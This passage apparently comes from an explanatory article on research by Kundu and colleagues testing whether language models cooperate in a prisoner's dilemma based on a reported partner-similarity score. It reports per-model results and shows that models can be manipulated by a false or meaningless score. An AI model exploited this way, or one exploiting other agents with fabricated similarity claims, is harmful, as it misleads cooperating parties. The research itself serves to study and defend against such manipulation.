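Kundu and colleagues extend the first line of reasoning to agents that are similar but not identical. Suppose two agents are cooperating, and one believes that if it defected, the other would also defect with probability b. With Axelrod's payoffs, it expects to earn b + 5(1 − b) by defecting and 3 by continuing to cooperate. It therefore has no incentive to switch when b is at least 1/2. At b = 0, the agent treats the other's choice as fixed, as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

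They then told nine language models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of the time when the reported similarity was 80 per cent, and it went back to defecting at higher levels. Each figure rests on only ten samples, but the differences between models are large. Even agents that really are copies will cooperate on these grounds only if their model reasons in this way.

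The models were also poor at judging whether the similarity score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A defector could therefore exploit such agents by presenting a false score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), an earlier theoretical paper, suggests that agents might instead cooperate after establishing that their policies came from similar learning procedures.
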